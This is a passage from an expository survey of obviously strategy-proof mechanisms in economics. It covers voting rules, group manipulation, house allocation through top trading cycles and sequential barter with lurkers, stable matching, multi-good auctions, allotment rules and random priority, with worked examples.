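Arribillaga and colleagues reached an equivalent result independently, for a finite number of policies. They describe each rule by the groups that can hold the result at or below each policy x. A group is *minimal* if it would lose this power without any one of its members. A rule is OSP exactly when it passes two tests at every policy except the highest:

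- For every number k up to the size of the largest minimal group, the minimal groups with k or more members have at least k − 1 members in common.
- If some minimal group has two or more members, then one voter who belongs to all the minimal groups of that kind must also have enough power at the next policy. She must form a minimal group there, either alone or together with the voters who belong to every minimal group at that policy.

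The three-voter median fails the first test, which requires the minimal groups at each policy to have at least one member in common. Its minimal groups are the three pairs of voters, and no voter belongs to all three pairs.

One of their examples shows what the second test does. Five voters choose between low, medium and high spending. The minimal groups that can hold spending at low are voter 1 alone, voters 2, 3 and 4, and voters 2, 3 and 5. The minimal groups that can hold it at medium or below are voter 1, voter 2 and voter 3, each alone, and voters 4 and 5 together. The game goes as follows:

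1. Voter 1 either chooses low or passes.
2. Voter 2 says whether she prefers low to medium. If she does, high is no longer possible and the game goes to step 3. If not, low is no longer possible and it goes to step 4.
3. Voter 3 may choose medium. If he passes, voter 4 may choose low. If she passes too, voter 5 chooses between low and medium.
4. Voters 1, 2 and 3 may each choose medium. If they all pass, voter 4 may choose high. If she passes too, voter 5 chooses between medium and high.

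Voter 2 is the only player who neither ends the game nor passes in step 2, so her move needs the most careful check. Suppose she likes medium best and high least. If she honestly rejects low, high remains possible, whereas accepting low would exclude it. Honesty is still safe because she can choose medium herself in step 4. The second test ensures that a voter who rejects one policy in this way can always end the game at the next one.

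A designer who already has a rule in mind can test it against this condition by checking its groups directly. Arribillaga and colleagues also give a procedure that builds an OSP game for every rule that passes.

### Groups and efficiency

Li proved that no group can gain by departing from honesty together in an OSP game. Arribillaga, Massó and Neme (2025), in *Group Obvious Strategy-proofness*, ask whether a designer could go further and make honesty obviously dominant for groups as well as individuals. Every joint lie must then include at least one member who has no reason to take part. At any point where the plan first requires her to depart from honesty, the worst result if the whole group is honest must be at least as good for her as the best result of the joint lie.

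Every OSP game meets this condition. A voter who considers lying alone allows for every move the others might make, including the moves her partners would make under the joint plan. Fixing the partners' plans only removes possibilities, so the worst result of honesty cannot get worse and the best result of lying cannot get better. Ordinary dominance, obvious dominance and the group versions of both therefore coincide in games where everyone announces preferences in public.

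When rankings are strict, every onto rule that no group can manipulate satisfies the Pareto condition. This includes every onto obviously strategy-proof (OSP) rule, since groups cannot manipulate OSP rules. An onto rule that is only strategy-proof may violate the condition.

When a council votes on three or more separate projects, only dictatorships are both strategy-proof and Pareto efficient.

### Decisions that depend on an unknown event

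Something similar happens when a group must decide in advance what to do in different circumstances. Suppose a council will build a library, a pool or a theatre next year, and must decide now which to build if the budget is large and which if it is small. The councillors disagree about which budget is more likely. One strategy-proof rule lets councillor 1 choose for the large budget and councillor 2 for the small one.

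| | Library | Theatre | Pool | Chance of a large budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 51% |
| Councillor 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 49% |

If both councillors are honest, the council will build the library if the budget is large and the pool if it is small, and each councillor expects a value of 0.51. If both named the theatre instead, each would get 0.9 for certain. Neither can gain by lying alone, but they can gain by lying together, so the rule is not obviously strategy-proof.

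In *Obviously Strategy-proof Choice of Social Acts*, Panda and Pramanik (2026) prove that no better rule exists. Their model allows any strict preferences over such plans that come from maximizing expected value, with at least three outcomes and two possible circumstances. Bahel and Sprumont (2020) had shown that many unanimous rules are strategy-proof in this setting. These rules all divide the circumstances among the voters and apply each voter's favourite outcome in the circumstances she receives. The division can depend on the voters' beliefs. For instance, one voter may receive whichever set of circumstances on a fixed list she considers most likely, while another receives the rest, or two voters may exchange shares if each considers the other's more likely.

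Panda and Pramanik first show that under any of these rules, a voter who receives some circumstances for one set of beliefs receives some for every set of beliefs. They then show that an obviously strategy-proof rule can give circumstances to only one voter, who therefore receives all of them and is a dictator.

### Reasoning about some voters but not others

OSP rules out so much partly because it allows voters no case-by-case reasoning about anyone. Arribillaga, Massó and Neme (2024), in *Obvious Strategy-proofness with Respect to a Partition*, let the designer divide the voters into blocks, whose members, they suggest, might have talked beforehand and formed a shared view of what each would do. A voter treats the plans of the others in her block as fixed, as under ordinary dominance. For everyone outside it, she compares the worst case after honesty with the best case after a lie. The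 requirement is ordinary strategy-proofness if all the voters form one block, and OSP if each voter is her own block. A rule that passes for one division also passes for any division that merges some of its blocks.

In their example, a proposal passes if voters 1 and 2 support it, if voters 1 and 3 do, or if voters 2, 4 and 5 do. No voter belongs to all three groups, so the rule is not OSP. But it passes the new test if voters 1 and 2 form one block, voter 3 another, and voters 4 and 5 a third. Voters 1 and 2 vote first, at the same time:

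| Voter 1 | Voter 2 | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The proposal passes |
| Yes | No | Voter 3 decides |
| No | Yes | The proposal passes only if voters 4 and 5 both support it |
| No | No | The proposal fails |

Suppose voter 1 supports the proposal. If she takes a yes vote from voter 2 as fixed, voting yes is certain to pass the proposal. If she takes a no vote from voter 2 as fixed, voting no is certain to defeat it, so voting yes cannot be worse. Either way, she can see that voting honestly is safe without predicting what voters 3, 4 and 5 will do.

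A similar game, with blocks voting one after another, implements every rule that passes this test and treats the members of each block alike. Each block has a quota. If more members than the quota support the proposal, it passes, and if fewer do, it fails. If the number equals the quota, the next block votes, or the proposal fails if this was the last block.

For rules that treat all voters alike, the new freedom is small. Apart from the two extreme quotas, such a rule meets the condition only if there is a single block, or if there are two blocks and one of them contains a single voter. Majority voting among five people therefore meets it if four vote simultaneously and the fifth, like a committee chair with a casting vote, votes only if they split two to two. The four no longer have to think about the chair, but they must still reason about one another case by case.

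If the blocks had two and three members, majority voting would again fail to be obviously strategy-proof. Suppose the block of three votes first, and a member who supports the proposal assumes that the other two will split. The other block can then defeat the proposal even if she votes yes, and pass it even if she votes no.

### Lies that look profitable

Another way to relax the requirement is to allow profitable lies that nobody can recognise as profitable without knowing how others will vote. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2026) applies this idea to groups by comparing the outcomes that are possible if a group votes honestly with those possible if its members lie together. The joint lie is obvious if it rules out an outcome that every member likes less than anything still possible, or if it makes possible an outcome that every member prefers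 to anything possible under honest voting.

Suppose seven people vote by plurality. Two rank the candidates a b c, two rank them b a c, and these four do not know how the other three will vote. If the four vote honestly, the other three may all vote for c, who would then win with three votes to two each for a and b. If the four agree to vote for a, the two who prefer b are lying, but a is certain to win. All four prefer a to c, so they can see that the lie protects them from c however the others vote.

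Even this much weaker requirement rules out many voting rules on the universal domain. Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that, with three or more candidates, dictatorships are the only onto rules that depend only on voters' favourites and give no group an obvious lie. Rules that can use the full rankings but must elect any candidate whom more than half the voters rank first also give some group an obvious lie when there are at least three voters and three candidates. The only exception is elections with four voters and three candidates, where Borda count passes, as does any rule that gives one point for a first place, none for a last place, and at least a half but less than two-thirds of a point for a second place.

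Obvious lies can require very large groups. Suppose one voter decides the outcome unless all the others agree on a different one. This rule has no dictator and satisfies the Pareto condition, and only a group with at least all but one of the voters can have an obvious lie. Under plurality, half the voters can be enough for an obvious lie.

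## Obviously strategy-proof allocation of houses and goods

All voters share the same outcome, but someone waiting for a house may care only about which house she gets. Three people can share out three houses in six ways, and there are 720 strict rankings of those six assignments. If each person cares only about her own house, she can have only six different preferences over the assignments. Each of these contains ties, because she gets each house in two of the assignments, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply.

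Serial dictatorship is the simplest rule for this problem. It is OSP if people take turns choosing from the remaining houses, as in the priority game that Li tested. The first person always gets her favourite house, but the others still have real choices.

### Trading houses

People who already own houses can trade them through *top trading cycles*. Everyone points to the owner of her favourite house, who may be herself. At least one loop must form. Everyone in a loop gets the house of the person she points to and leaves, and the others start again with the remaining houses. The result satisfies the Pareto condition, because those who leave in the first round get their favourites, and anyone who leaves later could do better only by taking a house from someone who left earlier.

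The rule is also strategy-proof. Suppose an honest person leaves in the third round. The loops in the first two rounds formed without her and would have formed whatever she did, so she could not have gotten the houses in them. Of the houses that remain, she gets the one she likes best.

To see why the rule is not OSP, suppose persons 1, 2 and 3 own houses a, b and c, and each likes her own house least. Person 1 then ranks the houses b c a or c b a, person 2 ranks them c a b or a c b, and person 3 ranks them a b c or b a c. An OSP game that worked for all rankings would also work for these. In that game, someone must make the first real choice, and her choice reveals which of her two rankings she has. Suppose it is person 1, and she ranks the houses b c a.

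| Person 2 points to | Person 3 points to | Person 1 gets, if she points to b | Person 1 gets, if she points to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | b | c |
| a | b | b | c |
| c | a | b | c |
| c | b | a | a |

In every row, pointing to b is at least as good for her as pointing to c. But if she points to b she may end up with a, and if she points to c she may get c, which she prefers to a. So honesty is not obviously dominant. The three people are in matching positions, so the same problem arises whoever moves first.

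### Two owners at a time

The problem does not arise with only two owners. If person 1 owns a and prefers b, she can offer to trade. At worst, person 2 refuses and she keeps a, which is the most she could get by refusing to trade.

Bade and Gonczarowski study a family of rules called *sequential barter*. At the start nobody owns a house. The designer hands out ownership gradually, to at most two people at a time, and may choose who comes next based on what earlier people have revealed. Suppose person 1 owns a and b, and person 2 owns c and d. Either may take one of her own houses and leave, and the other may then take any remaining house. If each prefers one of the other's houses, they swap. If person 1 likes c best, she risks nothing by waiting, because she can still choose from a, b and d if person 2 takes c.

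Sequential barter includes serial dictatorship, in which one person at a time owns everything. But Bade and Gonczarowski found that some OSP rules that satisfy the Pareto condition are not forms of sequential barter. In these rules, a third person can sometimes wait too, if the designer already knows which house she is waiting for.

A game for three people and three houses, which Pycia and Troyan use as an example, shows how this works:

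1. Person 1 may take a or b, or pass. If she takes one, person 2 chooses between the other two houses, and person 3 gets the last one.
2. If person 1 passes, she must like c best. Person 2 may now take b or pass, but she cannot have c. If she takes b, person 1 gets c and person 3 gets a.
3. If person 2 passes, person 3 may take any house.

| Person 3 takes | Person 1 gets | Person 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
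| a | c | b |
| b | c | a |
| c | Her choice of a or b | The other one |

Bade and Gonczarowski call person 1 a *lurker* for c after she passes. She gets c unless someone else with a right to it takes it, in which case she can still choose a or b. Passing is safe for her because at worst she gets the better of the two houses she turned down. Person 2 can get only a or b. If she prefers a, she can safely pass and become a lurker for a, because at worst she gets b, which she could have taken. Person 3 takes her favourite.

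Under this rule, person 2's ranking of a and b can decide who gets c. If persons 1 and 3 both like c best, person 1 gets it when person 2 prefers b to a, and person 3 gets it when person 2 prefers a to b.

Bade and Gonczarowski prove that a rule for assigning houses is OSP and satisfies the Pareto condition exactly when it is *sequential barter with lurkers*. At any time there may be any number of lurkers, each for a different house, but at most two other traders. They also question whether such games are obvious in the ordinary sense, because the argument that honesty is safe can be long and can change from one move to the next, whereas in a rising-price auction the same short argument works at every price.

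### What the Pareto condition does here

The designer can refuse to let person 2 have c without violating the Pareto condition, because person 1 has already revealed that she likes c best. Excluding someone from a house would normally be wasteful, since she might be the only person who wants it. Here c always goes to someone who likes it best, either person 1 or person 3, so no exchange involving c could help everyone in it.

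In house allocation, an onto rule need not satisfy the Pareto condition, even if it is OSP. Suppose person 1 ranks three houses and gets her first choice, while person 2 gets person 1's second choice and person 3 gets person 1's third. Person 1 has no reason to lie, and the others make no choices, so the game is OSP. Each of person 1's six rankings leads to a different assignment, so the rule is onto. It also satisfies the weak Pareto condition, because person 1 always gets her favourite. But if she ranks the houses a b c, person 2 gets b and person 3 gets c, even if they would both like to swap.

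For voting with strict rankings, resistance to group lies implied the Pareto condition. That argument fails here because person 1 doesn't care which houses the others get. She has no reason to lie to help them, and they cannot change the result without her.

### Priorities and stable matching

Cities and schools often allocate houses and seats by priority lists instead of ownership. Top trading cycles can use these lists if each house points to the person highest on its list who has not yet left. Bade and Gonczarowski report Troyan's result that this version is obviously strategy-proof exactly when the lists never make the houses point to more than two people at the same time.

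For example, suppose the priority order is 1, 2, 3, 4 at houses a and b, and 2, 1, 3, 4 at houses c and d. The houses start by pointing to persons 1 and 2. When one of them leaves, all the remaining houses point to the other, then to person 3 and finally to person 4. The rule is OSP. If person 3 instead had top priority at house a, the houses would start by pointing to three people, and the rule would not be OSP.

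Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski obtained an even more restrictive result for stable matching, in which no applicant and institution would both rather have each other than their assigned partners. They showed that when each side may have any preferences, no rule that always produces a stable matching, including deferred acceptance, is OSP for the applicants or for the institutions.

One rare exception is when all institutions rank the applicants in the same order. Deferred acceptance then gives the same result as serial dictatorship in that order, so an OSP game can implement it by letting the applicants choose in turn. When institutions' priorities differ, a designer usually has to choose between stability and obvious strategy-proofness.

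### Two goods at auction

The rising-price auction for one good is OSP, but adding a second good changes this.

Suppose a bidder values a bottle of wine at 4, a violin at 10, and the two together at 14. There is a rising-price auction for the wine and, later, another for the violin. The other violin bidders take no part in the wine auction and know nothing about it. When the price of the wine reaches 3, an honest bidder stays in. If she stays, at worst others outbid her for both goods and she gains nothing. If she leaves, at best nobody else wants the violin and she gets it for free, a gain of 10. Staying in is therefore not obviously dominant, although leaving the wine auction can't help her win the violin.

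This argument shows only that one particular game fails. Bade and Gonczarowski prove that, for two or more goods, no OSP auction can both always give each good to the bidder who values it most and charge losers nothing. The Pareto condition requires this allocation if the seller counts as one of the people affected.

Their proof uses two bidders, each with one of three pairs of values. The table below uses the simplest assumption about payments, that each good is sold in a second-price auction.

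| True values (wine, violin) | Gain from honesty if the rival has the same values | Lie | Rival's values | Gain from the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 2 | 0 | 8, 8 | 6, 6 | 22 − 12 = 10 |
| 8, 8 | 0 | 6, 6 | 20, 2 | 8 − 2 = 6 |
| 6, 6 | 0 | 8, 8 | 20, 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 |

The first bidder to make a real choice has at least two possible answers and three possible pairs of values, so some answer is honest for only one pair. Suppose she has that pair. If she answers honestly, her rival may have the same values, and she gains nothing. If she gives another answer and continues with the lie in the table, she may gain at least 4. Honesty is therefore not obviously dominant, whichever pair it is. Under other payment rules that charge losers nothing, she can gain at most 2 by being honest when her rival has the same values, while she can gain at least 8, 5 and 3 from the three lies.

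The efficiency requirement is essential. If the seller posts a price for each good and lets bidders buy in turn, the game is obviously strategy-proof for bidders with additive values, but a good may go to someone who values it less than a later bidder does.

Bade and Gonczarowski find it hard to believe that an auction for a violin, perhaps months later, would make honest bidding for the wine any less obvious, so they do not take this result as a reason to avoid selling two goods. The definition of obvious strategy-proofness seems too strict here, though it seems too lenient in the case of lurkers.

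*Two-way Greedy* (Ferraioli, Penna and Ventre, 2020) characterises all OSP rules for settings where each bidder either wins or loses. Such a rule decides on bidders one at a time, accepting one whose offer is good enough or rejecting one whose offer is too poor. It must approach each bidder from the same direction throughout, towards either acceptance or rejection, unless her result is already nearly settled. The rising-price auction, for example, works entirely by rejection. Because of this restriction, even the best OSP rule can fall short of the highest possible total value by a factor that grows with the size of the problem, though only logarithmically, when the winners need different amounts of a limited space such as advertising time.

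### Dividing a good

Dividing a single good among people who each want a particular amount is a much easier case. Their preferences over their own shares are single-peaked. In the earlier example of uniform rationing, four people who wanted 3, 1, 0 and 0 units shared four units, and person 1 asked for too little because she worried about how person 2 would react.

A different game for the same rule removes this worry. Everyone starts with one unit, an equal share, and states whether she wants more, less or exactly that amount. Person 2 has what she wants, so she keeps it and leaves. Persons 3 and 4 want less and person 1 wants more, so person 3 passes her unit to person 1, and then person 4 does the same. Before each transfer, anyone involved may stop and keep what she has. Everyone ends up with her favourite amount.

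Suppose person 1 still has one unit and says that she wants more. Whatever the others do, her share will stay the same or move towards 3, where she can stop. If she stops now, she gets one unit, and if she says she wants less, she gets one unit or none. Honesty is therefore obviously dominant for her, and the same reasoning applies to people who want less. Person 2 gets an equal share by asking for one unit, and *Not obviously manipulable allotment rules* (2023) treats this guarantee as a minimal requirement of fairness.

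Arribillaga and colleagues proved in 2023 that all *sequential allotment rules* are OSP. These rules start with guaranteed shares, which may differ between people, and adjust them step by step as some people take less or more than their guarantee. Uniform rationing is the case in which everyone starts with the same guarantee. In 1997 Barberà, Jackson and Neme had shown that sequential allotment rules are exactly the rules that are strategy-proof, satisfy the Pareto condition and ensure that when a change in one person's preferences raises or lowers her share, nobody else's share moves in the same direction.

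OSP therefore rules out none of the rules that meet these requirements. In the division game, a person's share moves only in the direction she has asked for, whereas the other voters can move the median away from a voter in either direction.

### How far ahead a player must plan

Obvious dominance assumes that a player can plan all her own future moves. If White can force a win at chess, White's winning plan is obviously dominant, because it wins whatever Black does. Pycia and Troyan's stricter standards limit how many of her own moves a player can plan. Her current move must be safe whatever happens beyond that limit, including her own later moves.

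| Own future moves she can plan | Name of the standard | A game that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| All | OSP | Chess, if White can force a win |
| The next one | One-step simple | A rising-price auction |
| None | Strongly OSP | Serial dictatorship, taking turns |

In a rising-price auction, a bidder who values the item at 4 needs to plan only one move ahead. When the price is 3, she can stay in and plan to leave at her next move, and she can make a new plan when that move comes. If she can't plan even one move ahead, she has to allow for staying in too long and paying 10, so staying in is no longer safe. But leaving gives up the chance to win at 3.

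For problems without money, Pycia and Troyan describe all OSP games when people may rank their own possible results in any strict order. Every such game is equivalent to a *millipede game*, possibly after an initial random draw. At each move, a player may take one of the results on offer and have no further moves, or pass if the game allows it. If a result that she still hoped for and was never able to take becomes impossible, the game must let her take anything she has turned down. The game with lurkers follows this rule, since person 1 can go back to a and b once person 3 takes c.

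Some millipede games require a great deal of foresight. In one of Pycia and Troyan's examples, two people take turns to accept or refuse houses from a list of 100. Suppose the first person likes house 100 best and house 1 second best, and can accept house 1 at her first move. Her obviously dominant plan is to refuse it. But she may then have to make dozens of moves before she can get either house, and she has to work through all of them to see that refusing is safe.

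One-step simplicity excludes this game. In effect, it requires that a player who passes can, at her next move, take either everything she has just turned down or everything that was still possible but not on offer. The three-person game with lurkers meets this requirement. When each person wins or loses a good and can make payments, every OSP rule also has a game that meets this stricter standard.

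Strong OSP is much more restrictive. Each player makes at most one choice that affects her own result, and if three or more results are possible for her, she picks one from a menu and gets it. With money, such a game amounts to posted prices, which buyers accept or refuse in turn. Posted prices cannot always give an item to the bidder who values it most if there are at least two bidders with at least three possible values each. Pycia and Troyan prove that each additional move of foresight makes more rules possible in some problems. They also cite experiments in which nearly everyone played strongly OSP games as the theory predicts.

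### Random priority

Serial dictatorship favours whoever chooses first. The usual remedy is *random priority*, in which people take turns choosing from the remaining houses in an order set by lottery. Pycia and Troyan (2024), in *The Random Priority Mechanism is Uniquely Simple, Efficient, and Fair*, prove that every OSP game that satisfies the Pareto condition and treats people symmetrically gives each assignment the same probability as random priority does. This result requires only OSP, not either of the stricter standards.

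Symmetry means that if two people exchange preferences, they also exchange their chances of getting each house. A designer can make any game symmetric by drawing lots for the roles. Suppose Ann and Ben both rank the houses in the order c, a, b, Cara ranks them c, b, a, and a lottery assigns the three of them the roles of persons 1, 2 and 3 in the game with lurkers. The table compares the six possible role assignments with the six possible orders under random priority.

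| Ann, Ben, Cara get | Orders under random priority | Roles 1, 2, 3 in the game with lurkers |
|---|---|---|
| c, a, b | Ann–Ben–Cara, Ann–Cara–Ben | Ann–Cara–Ben, Cara–Ben–Ann |
| a, c, b | Ben–Ann–Cara, Ben–Cara–Ann | Ben–Cara–Ann, Cara–Ann–Ben |
| a, b, c | Cara–Ann–Ben | Ann–Ben–Cara |
| b, a, c | Cara–Ben–Ann | Ben–Ann–Cara |

Each assignment results from the same number of draws under both rules, so it has the same probability. Pycia and Troyan prove the theorem by showing that the draws can be paired this way for any preferences and any OSP game that satisfies the Pareto condition.

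A weaker form of fairness, which only requires people with identical preferences to have identical chances, does not single out random priority. Pycia and Troyan report that even some strongly OSP rules satisfy both this condition and the Pareto condition without being equivalent to random priority.

The theorem applies the Pareto condition to the assignment after the draw, so before the draw everyone might prefer a different lottery. Pycia and Troyan credit Zhou with the result that, with three or more people, no strategy-proof rule can both give people with identical preferences identical chances and guarantee that no other lottery would be better for everyone. This is similar to the impossibility for lotteries over votes described earlier.

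Even a designer who doesn't require symmetry gains little from the more elaborate games. Suppose preferences are drawn from a probability distribution in which exchanging two people's preferences doesn't change how likely a profile is. Then the average share of people who get their first choice is the same under every OSP rule that satisfies the Pareto condition, as is the average share who get one of their top two choices and the average of any other statistic that doesn't depend on people's identities. On these measures, a game with several lurkers does as well as letting people choose in a random order.
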